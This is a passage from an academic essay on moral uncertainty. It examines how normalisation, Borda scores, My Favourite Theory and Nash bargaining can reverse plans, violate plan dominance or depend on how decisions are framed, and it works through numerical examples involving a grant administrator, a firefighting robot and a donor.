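Suppose Abdullah has all four applications on Monday and decides to fund the cash transfers, planning to send the money on Friday. On Thursday the migraine researchers withdraw. On Friday he normalises over the three remaining proposals and funds the disease programme instead, although neither his credences nor the merits of those proposals have changed. If he has already paid to prepare the cash transfers, he has wasted that money.

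Abdullah can reverse his plan even if it allows for the researchers' withdrawal, so a reversal need not come from learning something the plan left out. Suppose he knows on Monday that there is a one in four chance that they will withdraw. A policy now specifies which of four proposals to fund if they stay and which of three to fund if they withdraw, so he has twelve policies to choose from. If he normalises over the expected values of all twelve, the standard deviations are about 21.3 on theory 1 and 3.7 on theory 2, which gives a rate of about 0.18. This is below 0.2, so the best policy is to fund the cash transfers in either event. But if the researchers withdraw and he normalises again over the three remaining proposals, the rate rises to 1.10 and he abandons the policy. This is dynamically inconsistent, because the policy already specified what to do if they withdrew.

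Borda scores can also reverse a plan, because they depend on how many options a theory ranks between two others. Jason, the sales manager with three applicants, has 30 per cent credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30 per cent in B, C, A and 40 per cent in C, A, B. Suppose A withdraws after Jason has made his plan.

| Applicant | Borda score with all three | Borda score after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
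| A | 0 | – |
| B | −0.2 | **0.2** |
| C | **0.2** | −0.2 |

Jason planned to hire C, and B was his last choice. When A withdraws, B becomes his first.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss this case and accept the result, though they are unsure how serious an objection it is. They think people usually want a rule to ignore the removal of losing options for two reasons, and that neither applies here. One is the threat of money pumps, which they doubt. The other is tactical voting, where a voter misreports a ranking to get a better result. Moral theories cannot misreport their rankings, so an agent that misreported a theory's ranking would only be deceiving itself.

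That reply covers manipulation of the rankings but not of the menu of options. A charity that wanted Abdullah to fund cash transfers could arrange for someone to submit the migraine proposal without intending to carry it out. A reversal can also happen without bad faith, since applicants often withdraw and offers often expire.

### Ignoring options that are worse on every theory

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that the agent could equalise the variance over only the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The migraine research is not on it, so Abdullah would leave it out when setting the scale. If he counts only the proposals and not lotteries between them, his rate stays at 1.10 whether or not the researchers apply.

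They recommend a similar precaution for the Nash bargaining solution, because the migraine research could otherwise affect the fallback. If the fallback is the worst score on each theory among all four proposals, it is −50 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. The cash transfers then gain 60 and 10, for a product of 600, and beat the disease programme, which gains 65 and 9, for a product of 585. If Abdullah considers only the proposals on the frontier, the fallback is 10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. The product is then 0 for the cash transfers and 45 for the disease programme, so the disease programme wins. With equal credences, weighting the products doesn't change their order.

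The solution works for hopeless options, but many options that lapse are not hopeless. Suppose Abdullah has slightly more credence, 0.51, in the theory that counts only humans. Over the first three proposals, the disease programme still wins. Now suppose the vegan campaigners withdraw. Their proposal was on the frontier because it was the best on theory 1. With two proposals left, normalisation amounts to a vote weighted by credence, and the cash transfers win by 0.51 to 0.49. Similarly, Jason can't leave anyone out, because no applicant is worse than another on all three theories.

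A small change in an option's value can also change Abdullah's choice by putting that option on the frontier. If the migraine research were worth 10 on theory 2, the cash transfers would equal it on that theory and beat it on theory 1, so the research would stay off the frontier and Abdullah would fund the disease programme. If the research were worth 10.1, it would join the frontier, the rate would drop to 0.15, and he would fund the cash transfers. It seems wrong that such a tiny improvement in a proposal he wouldn't fund either way should redirect the money.

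Cleverer ways of selecting options may not help. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post about work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, notes that every normalisation which respects unanimous verdicts either lets one theory dictate the choice or makes it depend on irrelevant alternatives. It also says the search for a principled method has failed "in a certain sense". The 2020 article reaches a more confident conclusion, that variance normalisation is the best method of its kind.

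### Including every plan in the decision tree

Another repair is to set the scale once, over all the plans available at the start, and keep it. Abdullah would still use his Monday rate of 0.18 on Friday, and would fund the cash transfers whether or not the researchers withdrew. Since a finite tree contains finitely many plans, this repair also avoids difficulties with infinite sets of options.

But, as in the earlier two-step example, keeping an old scale violates separability, and the results can be odd. If the chance of withdrawal in Abdullah's case had been one in two instead of one in four, his rate on Monday would have been about 0.23, and his best policy would have been to fund the disease programme in either event. So two administrators could have the same credences and face the same three proposals on Friday, after the migraine researchers have withdrawn, yet one would fund the cash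 transfers and the other the disease programme, only because the withdrawal had been more likely for one of them.

Gustafsson adds that there is no plausible reason to give the first point in the tree special authority over later choices. Where the tree begins is often a matter of convenience. If Abdullah had begun planning on the previous Friday, when a fifth application was still possible, he would have had a different set of plans and perhaps a different rate. An agent can make itself consistent by choosing a starting point and sticking to it, but that choice then affects which theory prevails.

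### Including every possible option

We can avoid choosing a starting point by making the set of options as wide as possible. Normalisation is *narrow* if it uses only the current menu, and *broad* if it uses every situation the agent might face. The terms come from the economist Amartya Sen. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested a broad method that pools all conceivable options. But many theories score an option differently depending on what else is available, so there may be no single score to put in the pool. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to calculate the variance within each menu the agent could face, then equalise the expected variance across menus.

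They give two reasons for preferring a broad method. Narrow methods produce the voting cycles described earlier. More importantly, a broad method allows a decision to have higher stakes on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method must give their theories equal influence on that menu. With a broad method, the exchange rate never depends on the current menu, so Abdullah would not change his mind when the researchers withdrew. In effect, he would use a single fixed rate for all his decisions, though it would be derived from the theories' own scores.

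Many theories have no limit on how good or bad an option can be. Under total utilitarianism, for example, we can always improve a world by adding another happy person, so there is no best option and we cannot apply range normalisation. Borda scores can also be undefined, since an option may beat infinitely many others and lose to infinitely many, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value.

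MacAskill and colleagues handle this with a probability measure, which gives every set of options a weight and the full set a weight of 1. If the options below some option have weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total weight is 1/2, although there are infinitely many of them. The measure also gives many theories with no upper limit a finite variance, but not all, because the weights have to shrink quickly enough compared with the scores. Suppose the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and option n has weight 1/2ⁿ. If a theory gives option n a score of n, the mean and the variance are both 2. If it gives option n a score of 2ⁿ, each option adds 1 to the mean, so even the mean is infinite.

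The measure also supplies the shares that keep the Borda scores from changing when an option is divided. To show why these shares are needed, MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent, Sophie, who sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing, flick a switch to divert the train towards one person, who would be killed, or push a large man onto the track, which would kill him but stop the train. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30 per cent in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. Under one of them, flicking the switch and pushing the man are equally wrong, while under the other, pushing is worse.

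| Option | Borda score with one way to flick the switch | Borda score with two ways |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | **0.6** |
| Flick the switch | **0.5** | 0.5 (each way) |
| Push the man | −0.9 | −1.6 |

Under the Borda rule, if Sophie notices that the switch can go left or right with the same result, she should now let the five workers die. Variance normalization has a similar defect. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. With a measure over the options, the split changes neither the Borda result nor the variances.

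Gustafsson objects that this works for dividing an option but not for adding one. Suppose the railway installs a second switch with exactly the same effect as the first. Sophie's prior probability for the two switches together is greater than for the first alone, so an agent that normalises over its menu with these weights will give them more total weight. If all four options now have equal weight, doing nothing again ranks highest, but a second switch does not seem to be a reason to let five people die.

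Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors take the weights from the agent's fundamental prior, the fixed set of credences it starts from before taking any evidence into account. They recognise that using the agent's current credences about its options would lead to problems over time, because these change as it learns and acts, and the exchange rate would change with them. The agent might be required to choose A while knowing that, once it had, it would wish it had chosen B, only because the measure had changed.

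Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now could depend on the priors she had in the past. He compares this with the special authority that resolute choice gives to an earlier point in time. The comparison is fair if a prior is just a fact about someone's psychology, as it is for subjective Bayesians. It is less convincing if rationality determines which prior everyone should have, because the prior is then a permanent standard. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors do not choose between these views, and say only that the agent will have some prior.

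Marcus Pivato's 2021 review of *Moral Uncertainty* criticises the measure more directly. According to Gustafsson, who agrees, Pivato points out that MacAskill and colleagues neither motivate nor justify it. Gustafsson calls it an ad hoc addition that their theory needs to work. This seems slightly harsh, since the same device handles infinite menus, unbounded theories and divided options. But that shows only that some measure would be useful, not which one to use, and the choice can determine the verdict. Suppose we give some of the weight to the migraine research and divide the rest equally among Abdullah's first three proposals. The cash transfers win if the migraine research has more than about 15 per cent of the total, and the disease programme wins if the migraine research has less.

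Broad normalisation may also preserve the original problem on a larger scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the best choice should not depend on whether the set of all possible options includes ones that are worse on every theory. An agent could do countless terrible things to animals, nearly all of them as pointless as the migraine research. If normalisation gives these options much weight, they increase the spread of values under any theory that gives moral weight to animals, which reduces that theory's influence on every ordinary decision. The result is consistent over time, but it can still be wrong.

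MacAskill and Ord co-wrote the article in favour of broad normalisation, but their book with Krister Bykvist, published the same year, tentatively favours the narrow version. One reason is that an agent using the broad version would need to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and it will usually have no idea. The book also rejects the argument about stakes, because if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision, so a narrow method cannot misrepresent it. The article accepts that the broad version is hard to use but treats it as a criterion of what is right, leaving open what procedure people should follow.

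An agent could still estimate the broad exchange rate from the decisions it has faced so far, much as some designers of trained agents have averaged each theory's variance over the states the agent visits. But each new decision would change the estimate. Abdullah's rate would fall after he received the migraine proposal and recover slowly as more ordinary applications arrived, so he might make a plan soon after receiving the proposal and later decide not to carry it out.

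## Can every theory agree that the agent's plan is worse than another?

My Favourite Theory protects an agent from value pumps only while its favourite theory stays the same, and an agent about to read a new moral argument may know that its favourite could change. Gustafsson, who had helped defend the rule in 2014, argued in 2022 that such an agent can end up following a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory it takes seriously. This can happen even if nobody offers the agent a series of trades and its preferences aren't cyclic.

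In his example, the agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. It knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, and it considers each equally likely to be the one supported. When it learns which theory the argument supports, its credence in that theory will rise to 0.5 + e, and its credence in the other will fall to 0.5 − e, where e is less than 1/4. It will then choose between Up and Down. The value of Up depends on which theory the argument supports.

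| News | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Favours theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |

An agent that follows its favourite theory goes Up either way, because whichever theory the news favours becomes its favourite and ranks Up above Down by 5 to 4.

To work out what this plan is worth if theory 1 is true, we need the probability that the news will favour theory 1, given that theory 1 is true. By the definition of conditional probability, this is

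P(news favours 1 | theory 1) = P(theory 1 | news favours 1) × P(news favours 1) / P(theory 1) = (0.5 + e) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5 + e.

On theory 1, the expected value of following the favourite is therefore (0.5 + e) × 5 + (0.5 − e) × 1 = 3 + 4e. Always going Down is worth 4. The example is symmetrical, so the same two values hold on theory 2. Since e is less than 1/4, 3 + 4e is less than 4. If e is 0.1, for instance, the agent's plan is worth 3.4 on both theories and the alternative is worth 4.

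Comparing Up with Down on theory 1 alone shows where the loss comes from. If theory 1 is true, the news favours it with probability 0.6, in which case going Up gains one unit. The news favours theory 2 with probability 0.4, in which case going Up loses three units. The expected gain is 0.6 and the expected loss is 1.2. The argument doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories. If we multiplied all of theory 2's scores by a thousand, the agent's plan would score 3,400 on that theory and always going Down would still score higher, at 4,000.

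There are four plans in all. With e = 0.1, their expected values are as follows.

| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up whatever the news | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up only if the news favours theory 1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Up only if the news favours theory 2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always Down | 4 | 4 |

Before the news, the second plan is best according to theory 1 and the third plan is best according to theory 2, so the agent that follows its favourite theory after the news carries out a plan that is best according to neither. Stronger evidence would remove the problem. If e were 0.3, following the favourite theory would be worth 4.2 on both theories, and always going Down would be the dominated plan.

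The other rules that don't use exchange rates fail in the same way. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, range normalisation and variance normalisation all amount to a vote weighted by credence when there are only two options. Once the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, each picks Up, whichever theory the news favours. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent has no earlier choice it could make differently.

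### The principle that these rules violate

Gustafsson's Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance forbids an agent from following a plan if another available plan has a greater expected value conditional on each theory in which the agent has any credence. A stronger version also forbids a plan if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The argument needs only the weak version.

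Moral uncertainty doesn't excuse an agent that violates the principle. The agent doesn't know which column of the table is right, but it knows that always going Down beats always going Up in both.

Gustafsson adds an earlier choice between this decision tree and an exact copy of it, because it may seem strange to compare plans at a point where the agent has nothing to decide. The agent now has a decision to make at the start, and any plan that goes Up whatever the news is still worse according to both theories than one that always goes Down. The agent could avoid the loss by committing to Down before learning the news, but Gustafsson objects that it would then be ignoring moral evidence.

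The principle assumes that each theory values a risky plan by its expected value. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, some theories treat risk differently, for example by judging a gamble by its worst outcome. Such a theory would also favour always going Down here, since going Up might yield only 1, but in other cases its ranking of plans could differ from their ranking by expected value.

### Stakes that do not depend on the news

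A more obvious complaint is that the menu depends on which theory the argument supports. Gustafsson concedes that this may seem unrealistic and gives a second case without that dependence. The agent again starts with a credence of 0.5 in each theory and learns which one the new argument favours. A separate random event, such as a coin toss, then determines the menu. Down is always worth 6 on both theories, while Up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other.

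| News favours | Coin | Up (theory 1, theory 2) | Down (theory 1, theory 2) | Favourite theory's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Heads | 7, 1 | 6, 6 | Up |
| Theory 1 | Tails | 1, 7 | 6, 6 | Down |
| Theory 2 | Heads | 7, 1 | 6, 6 | Down |
| Theory 2 | Tails | 1, 7 | 6, 6 | Up |

If theory 1 is true, following the favourite is worth

(0.5 + e) × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6) + (0.5 − e) × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) = 5 + 3e.

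Theory 2 gives the same figure by symmetry. Always going Down is worth 6 on both theories, so the agent's plan is worse on both whenever e is less than 1/3. With e = 0.1, the plan is worth 5.3. The four voting rules again make the same choices as My Favourite Theory.

This version is much harder to dismiss. Anyone who reads moral arguments while facing choices that come up for unrelated reasons is in roughly this position, although real choices are rarely so symmetrical.

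### Why the expectations are conditional on each theory

With e = 0.1, these calculations give a probability of 0.6 that the news favours theory 1 if theory 1 is true, although the agent's overall probability is only 0.5. Someone might object that the truth of a moral theory does not affect what philosophers publish, and could use *imaging*, a method that the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1976. To image on theory 1, we move the credence in each possible world where theory 1 is false to the closest world where it is true. The same paper appears in that world, so the probability that the news favours theory 1 stays at 0.5.

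Imaging would not help My Favourite Theory. Following the favourite would be worth 3 instead of 3.4 in the first case, and 5 instead of 5.3 in the second, so it would fall further behind. But imaging would change how plausible the dominance principle is, as Gustafsson shows with a third case in which the agent's credence in the favoured theory rises to 0.75.

| News | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
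|---|---|---|---|
| Favours theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 2 | 6 |
| Favours theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | Down | 6 | 2 |

Suppose a unit is worth the same on both theories. If the news favours theory 1, the expected choiceworthiness of Up is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, and that of Down is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The agent should therefore go Up, and by symmetry it should also go Up if the news favours theory 2. The two methods give different results for this plan.

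| Plan | Expected value conditional on either theory | Expected value after imaging on either theory |
|---|---|---|
| Up whatever the news | 4 | 3 |
| Down whatever the news | 3 | 4 |

A dominance principle based on imaging would therefore forbid an agent from maximising expected choiceworthiness even when the agent had a good exchange rate between theories. Gustafsson concludes that the imaging version is implausible. His argument won't persuade someone who already rejects expected choiceworthiness, but there is a more direct reason to use conditional probabilities.

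In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski describes people whose factual beliefs depend on their moral ones. An angel gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good. She can tell from a squeal inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, these values are swapped. Heloise has credence 0.5 in each theory, so she thinks the box is equally likely to hold either creature.

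Opening the box is worth +1 whichever theory is true, because the box must contain an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is true. But if she uses the even chances on each theory, opening it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on both, and she wrongly concludes that she should leave it closed. Podgorski therefore assesses each theory's verdict with the factual credences the agent would have conditional on that theory, and revises the ordinary dominance principle in the same way.

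Another of Podgorski's examples shows the same dependence without angels. A wise friend volunteers on Saturdays for whichever cause she judges worthiest. Someone who trusts her judgement but doesn't know her views will base his guess about where she is partly on his own beliefs about which cause is worthiest. Gustafsson's agent makes a similar prediction when it expects a good new argument to support the true theory more often than the false one.

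Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, disputes Podgorski's further conclusion that people who think only factual uncertainty matters cannot explain why Heloise should open the box. They can say that her trust in the angel is reason enough, without any credences about theories or creatures. Robinson compares the case to getting a pie from a friend who, nine times out of ten, gives you one you will enjoy. Even if you cannot tell from the pie's name whether it is the real one or the bakery's prank version, treating the two as equally likely would be a mistake, because it ignores what you know about your friend. Her reply does not help a defender of imaging, because it too relies on the connection between the angel's promise and the value of what is in the box.

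### Must a rule without exchange rates follow the favourite?

Gustafsson thinks the problem extends beyond the rules he examines. He argues that an agent cannot satisfy plan dominance, satisfy separability (so that its choice ignores options it can no longer reach), and do without exchange rates, though all three are desirable. If an agent faces a single choice between Up, worth 5 and 1 on the two theories, and Down, worth 4 and 4, then without an exchange rate all we can say is that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible. He writes that it is hard to see how a conscientious person could do anything but follow the more credible one, which favors Up. Separability then requires the agent to choose the same way when it faces this menu after the news. By symmetry, it must also choose Up on the other menu, so it follows the dominated plan.

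The questionable step is that the agent must follow the more credible theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of Nash bargaining needs no exchange rate. If the fallback is the worst available score on each theory, then under it, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 should go Up with probability 0.6. Philanthropists often do something similar with money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the widespread intuition that a donor who is uncertain between two theories should divide her gifts between the charities they favour, in proportion to her credence in each theory.

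But the result also holds for these compromises. Suppose the agent goes Up with probability 0.6 on both menus. Its plan is worth 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.64 on each theory. This is better than following the favourite but still less than 4. A donor who puts 60 per cent of her money into Up and 40 per cent into Down gets the same 3.64 if value is proportional to money.

Even in a single choice, proportional division can produce a result that every theory ranks below another option. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. The agent is uncertain between a theory that counts all animals equally and one that gives a canary a quarter of the moral weight of a giraffe. Partly blocking both shafts would kill every animal, while blocking neither would save 16 units of value on the first theory and 8 on the second. Kaczmarek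 and colleagues therefore reject simple proportional division in favour of bargaining.

We can reach a version of Gustafsson's conclusion without the questionable step. The argument applies to any rule that evaluates each menu separately, uses no exchange rate, and treats theories alike apart from their credences. Each theory's zero and unit are arbitrary, so when two theories disagree on a two-option menu, we can always rescale each theory's scores to 1 and 0. Only the credences can then affect the rule's choice. When those are 0.6 and 0.4, the rule must choose the more credible theory's option with the same probability, q, on every such menu. My Favourite Theory sets q at 1, and Nash bargaining with the worst-case fallback sets it at 0.6.

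In Gustafsson's first case, the rule's plan is worth 3.4q + 4(1 − q) on both theories, which is less than 4 unless q is 0. If Up is instead worth 7 on the theory the news favours and 3 on the other, and Down is still worth 4, then always going Up is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 on both theories. The rule's plan is then worth 5.4q + 4(1 − q), which is less than 5.4 unless q is 1. No value of q avoids domination in both cases.

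This argument does not cover two kinds of rule. The first kind does not treat theories alike. For example, an agent that always obeyed theory 1, however little credence it gave that theory, would need no exchange rate and would never follow a plan that theory 1 ranked below another available plan. But such an agent would hardly be responding to moral uncertainty.

The other kind uses information from outside the menu. An agent that bargains from a fallback worth 0 on both theories goes Down for certain, as in the original choice between Up and Down, even if it could not now choose that fallback. The fallback lets the agent compare gains proportionally within each theory. Up gains 25 per cent more than Down on theory 1 and 75 per cent less on theory 2, whatever unit each theory uses. The agent also goes Down on the mirror-image menu, so it follows the plan that both theories prefer. If the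 fallback doesn't depend on what the agent could have done earlier, the rule also respects separability. Gustafsson's claim that one must follow the more credible theory is therefore too strong.

The escape doesn't last, however. Keep the fallback at 0, but let Up be worth 9 on the theory that the news favours and 1 on the other, and let Down be worth 5 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a result that gives the bargaining solution for two options. We draw a straight line through the options' scores, and extend it in both directions until one theory or the other gains nothing over the fallback. Here the line runs from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 pick out the point 6 and 4. That point lies between the two options, so the agent reaches it by going Up with probability 0.25. (If it lay beyond them, the agent would take the nearer option for certain, which is what happened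 in the previous example.)

| Plan | Expected value on each theory |
|---|---|
| Bargain again after the news | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 |
| Always go Up | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 |

Bargaining was cautious enough to avoid the dominated plan in Gustafsson's case, but it is too cautious here. Maximizing the product of the gains favors an even division between the theories on each menu, even though a very uneven division would have higher expected value according to both theories.

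This leaves the conflict largely intact. A rule that uses an outside benchmark may satisfy plan dominance in one case and violate it in another. Broad normalisation also uses outside information, but it uses it to produce a single exchange rate. Gustafsson ends up more sympathetic to expected choiceworthiness, because it satisfies both plan dominance and separability as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. He also mentions the more drastic possibility that rationality requires certainty in one moral theory but, as he says, that is little help to someone who doesn't know which theory to be certain of.

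Separability is less compelling if one of the theories gives moral weight to promises or forgone options. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that both theories in his examples are forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their outcomes, so the agent has no such reason to consider the past.

### When the weights differ between actions

In Gustafsson's cases, every theory objects to the agent's plan. The theories never all oppose a single choice, because the agent applies the same credences to both options on a menu. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose giving each action its own set of credences, and show that an agent can then make a single choice that every theory opposes.

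In one example, a small firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin, which is scarce because the country is under blockade, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can save only one. It has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which applies a rule where it has one and otherwise judges by consequences. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving the patient but none about the insulin. The left room is the better choice under both theories.

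Szabo and Modgil argue that an agent should trust a theory less where the circumstances make its evaluations unreliable. FROBO has little computing power, so it multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever that theory relies on calculating consequences. It does this separately for each room, then rescales each room's credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on calculation, so the credences return to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only act utilitarianism does, so its credence falls to 0.13 and the other theory's rises to 0.87.

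| | Left room: credence | Left room: value | Right room: credence | Right room: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

FROBO goes right, although both theories rank left higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a rule to rank one action above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that violations are possible whenever context can give the credences for each action any values and the rule is responsive enough to those credences, as expected choiceworthiness is.

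Szabo and Modgil trace the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate even though, they say, every department admitted women at a higher rate. More women had applied to the departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, the theory that gives low numbers has more weight in the left room, and the theory that gives high numbers has more weight in the right room. They conclude that the violation is not really a problem, and that it shows the limits of rules that ignore context.

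The comparison with Berkeley's admissions explains the arithmetic, but it seems to count against using the combined scores to guide action. To find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, we should look at the departments, because the overall figure reflects where people applied. Likewise, the comparisons within each theory show which room is better, while the combined scores reflect which theory has more weight in each room.

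FROBO's choice also depends on where a theory's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding one point to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves the theory unchanged, since only the differences between its scores matter. But the point adds 0.6 to the left room's total and 0.13 to the right's, so the totals become 2.8 and 2.74, and FROBO goes left instead of right. An agent that uses the same credences for every option avoids this problem, because the extra point raises every total equally.

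FROBO could take its limited computing power into account without changing its credences. If it distrusts the estimate of 4 for the insulin under two-level utilitarianism, it can lower the estimate to allow for likely errors. Suppose it lowers it to 1. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, the left room scores 1 and the right room 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. The right room now ranks higher under two-level utilitarianism too, so FROBO no longer acts against a ranking that all its theories share.

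## What changes when decisions are settled together instead of separately?

An agent that settles each decision separately cannot favour one theory where the stakes are highest according to that theory and another theory elsewhere. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the case of Jenny to show how much can be lost this way. Jenny has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and faces two choices that don't affect each other. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction.

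Under total utilitarianism (theory 1), killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and the extinction work is far better than helping homeless people. Under common-sense morality (theory 2), killing is far worse than letting die, and helping homeless people is slightly better than the extinction work. Each cell gives the theory 1 score, then the theory 2 score.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
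|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On theory 1, 19 units depend on the donation and only 1 on the killing. On theory 2 it is the other way round.

Jenny can treat these as two small decisions or as one larger decision with four options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call these small-world and grand-world models. If she bargains over each choice separately, with the worst available score on each theory as the fallback, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss each time. All four results are then equally likely, so the expected value is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0 on theory 1 and also 0 on theory 2.

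If Jenny bargains over both choices at once, she can exclude killing one and giving to homeless people, because letting two die and funding the extinction work is better on both theories. The worst remaining score is −10 on each theory. Measured from there, letting two die and funding the extinction work gains 19 on both theories, for a product of 361. The other two options each gain 20 on one theory and nothing on the other, for a product of 0. No lottery has a higher product than 361, so Jenny chooses to let the two die and fund the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories.

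The improvement comes from a trade. Compared with two coin tosses, theory 1 loses a half chance of its preferred result in the first choice, worth 0.5, and gains a half chance of its preferred donation, worth 9.5. Theory 2 makes the reverse exchange and also gains 9 overall. Neither calculation requires an exchange rate between the theories, because each compares a loss and a gain within a single theory. The credences don't need to be equal either, since the joint bargain stays at 9 and 9 for any credence in theory 1 between 0.05 and 0.95.

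### Is dependence on the frame a fault?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this result against bargaining, even though the grand-world answer looks right. The grandest model would include every choice Jenny will ever face, and nobody could use it. A usable rule therefore has to give roughly the right answer in smaller models. Since there is no special reason to treat any one smaller model as the correct one, the rule should give the same answer in many of them, but bargaining's answer changes with the model.

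Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate gives the same result whether the choices are made separately or together, provided the two issues are independent under each theory. If a unit is worth the same on both theories, letting two die wins the first choice by 19 to 1, and the extinction work wins the second by 19 to 1. Jenny therefore reaches 9 and 9 without considering the choices together. Any rate between 1/19 and 19 gives the same result, so she could also carry the joint bargain into later choices as a fixed pair of weights.

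But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that an agent that normalises over its current menu has the same trouble as one that bargains. On each of Jenny's two-option menus, normalisation produces a tied vote. Over all four options together, the two theories have the same variance, and the compromise wins easily. The objection therefore favours only versions of expected choiceworthiness that use fixed exchange rates.

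*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) gives a more everyday example. A student has credence 0.4 in a theory that prioritises reducing existential risk and 0.6 in one that prioritises reducing poverty. She must choose a career and decide where to donate. Considering each choice separately suggests splitting both her career and her donations 40–60, but someone who divides her career between two fields will probably achieve little in either. If she considers both choices together, she might specialise in one field and give much more of her money to the other. Plant replies to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that this only shows how complicated decisions are. Planning a life is hard even for someone with no moral doubts, and it doesn't follow that she should use a simplistic rule.

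Complexity alone is a weak objection, but bargaining makes planning harder than it would be for a person without moral doubts. Someone certain of one theory could settle Jenny's two questions separately and lose nothing, because neither affects the other. Under bargaining, each decision affects all the others simply because it offers something to trade.

Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant, later gave a fuller answer, decisionism, on which an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, which rules out the grandest model. But Jenny can decide on any of her four combinations, so she should bargain over all four. This makes the choice of frame less arbitrary, though the verdict still depends on what the agent knows. If Jenny heard about the $1 million only after making the first choice, the verdict would again be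 two coin tosses.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have become less critical of bargaining. In their 2019 manuscript, they tentatively ranked it below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the version published in 2024 concludes that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### Keeping a bargain that is half complete

Even if Jenny considers both choices together, she may have to carry them out on different days. Suppose she lets the two people die today, as the joint bargain requires, and will make the donation tomorrow. Tomorrow she can choose only between the two donations, and if she bargains again over those, she tosses a coin.

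| Course | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each choice | 0 | 0 |
| Make the joint bargain and keep it | 9 | 9 |
| Make the joint bargain, then bargain again over the donation | −0.5 | 9.5 |

In the last row, theory 2 has already received its side of the trade, but theory 1 gets only half of what it was due, which leaves it worse off than if there had been no bargain.

Predicting her later choice doesn't help Jenny. If she expects to toss a coin tomorrow whatever she does today, then today she is choosing only between killing and letting die, and she tosses a coin for that too. She ends up with 0 on both theories, although a plan worth 9 on both was available. To get 9, she has to treat the bargain as binding even after the choice that made it worthwhile has passed. This is called resolute choice, and it violates separability.

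### Tossing the coin again

The Nash rule can also go wrong over time when there is only one decision. Suppose a donor has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and must give her whole budget to one of two charities. One theory scores the first charity 1 and the second 0, and the other theory does the reverse. If the fallback is 0 on both theories, tossing a fair coin between the charities has a product of 0.25, while choosing either one outright has a product of 0. The rule therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible results, as it did with the lottery between Up and Down.

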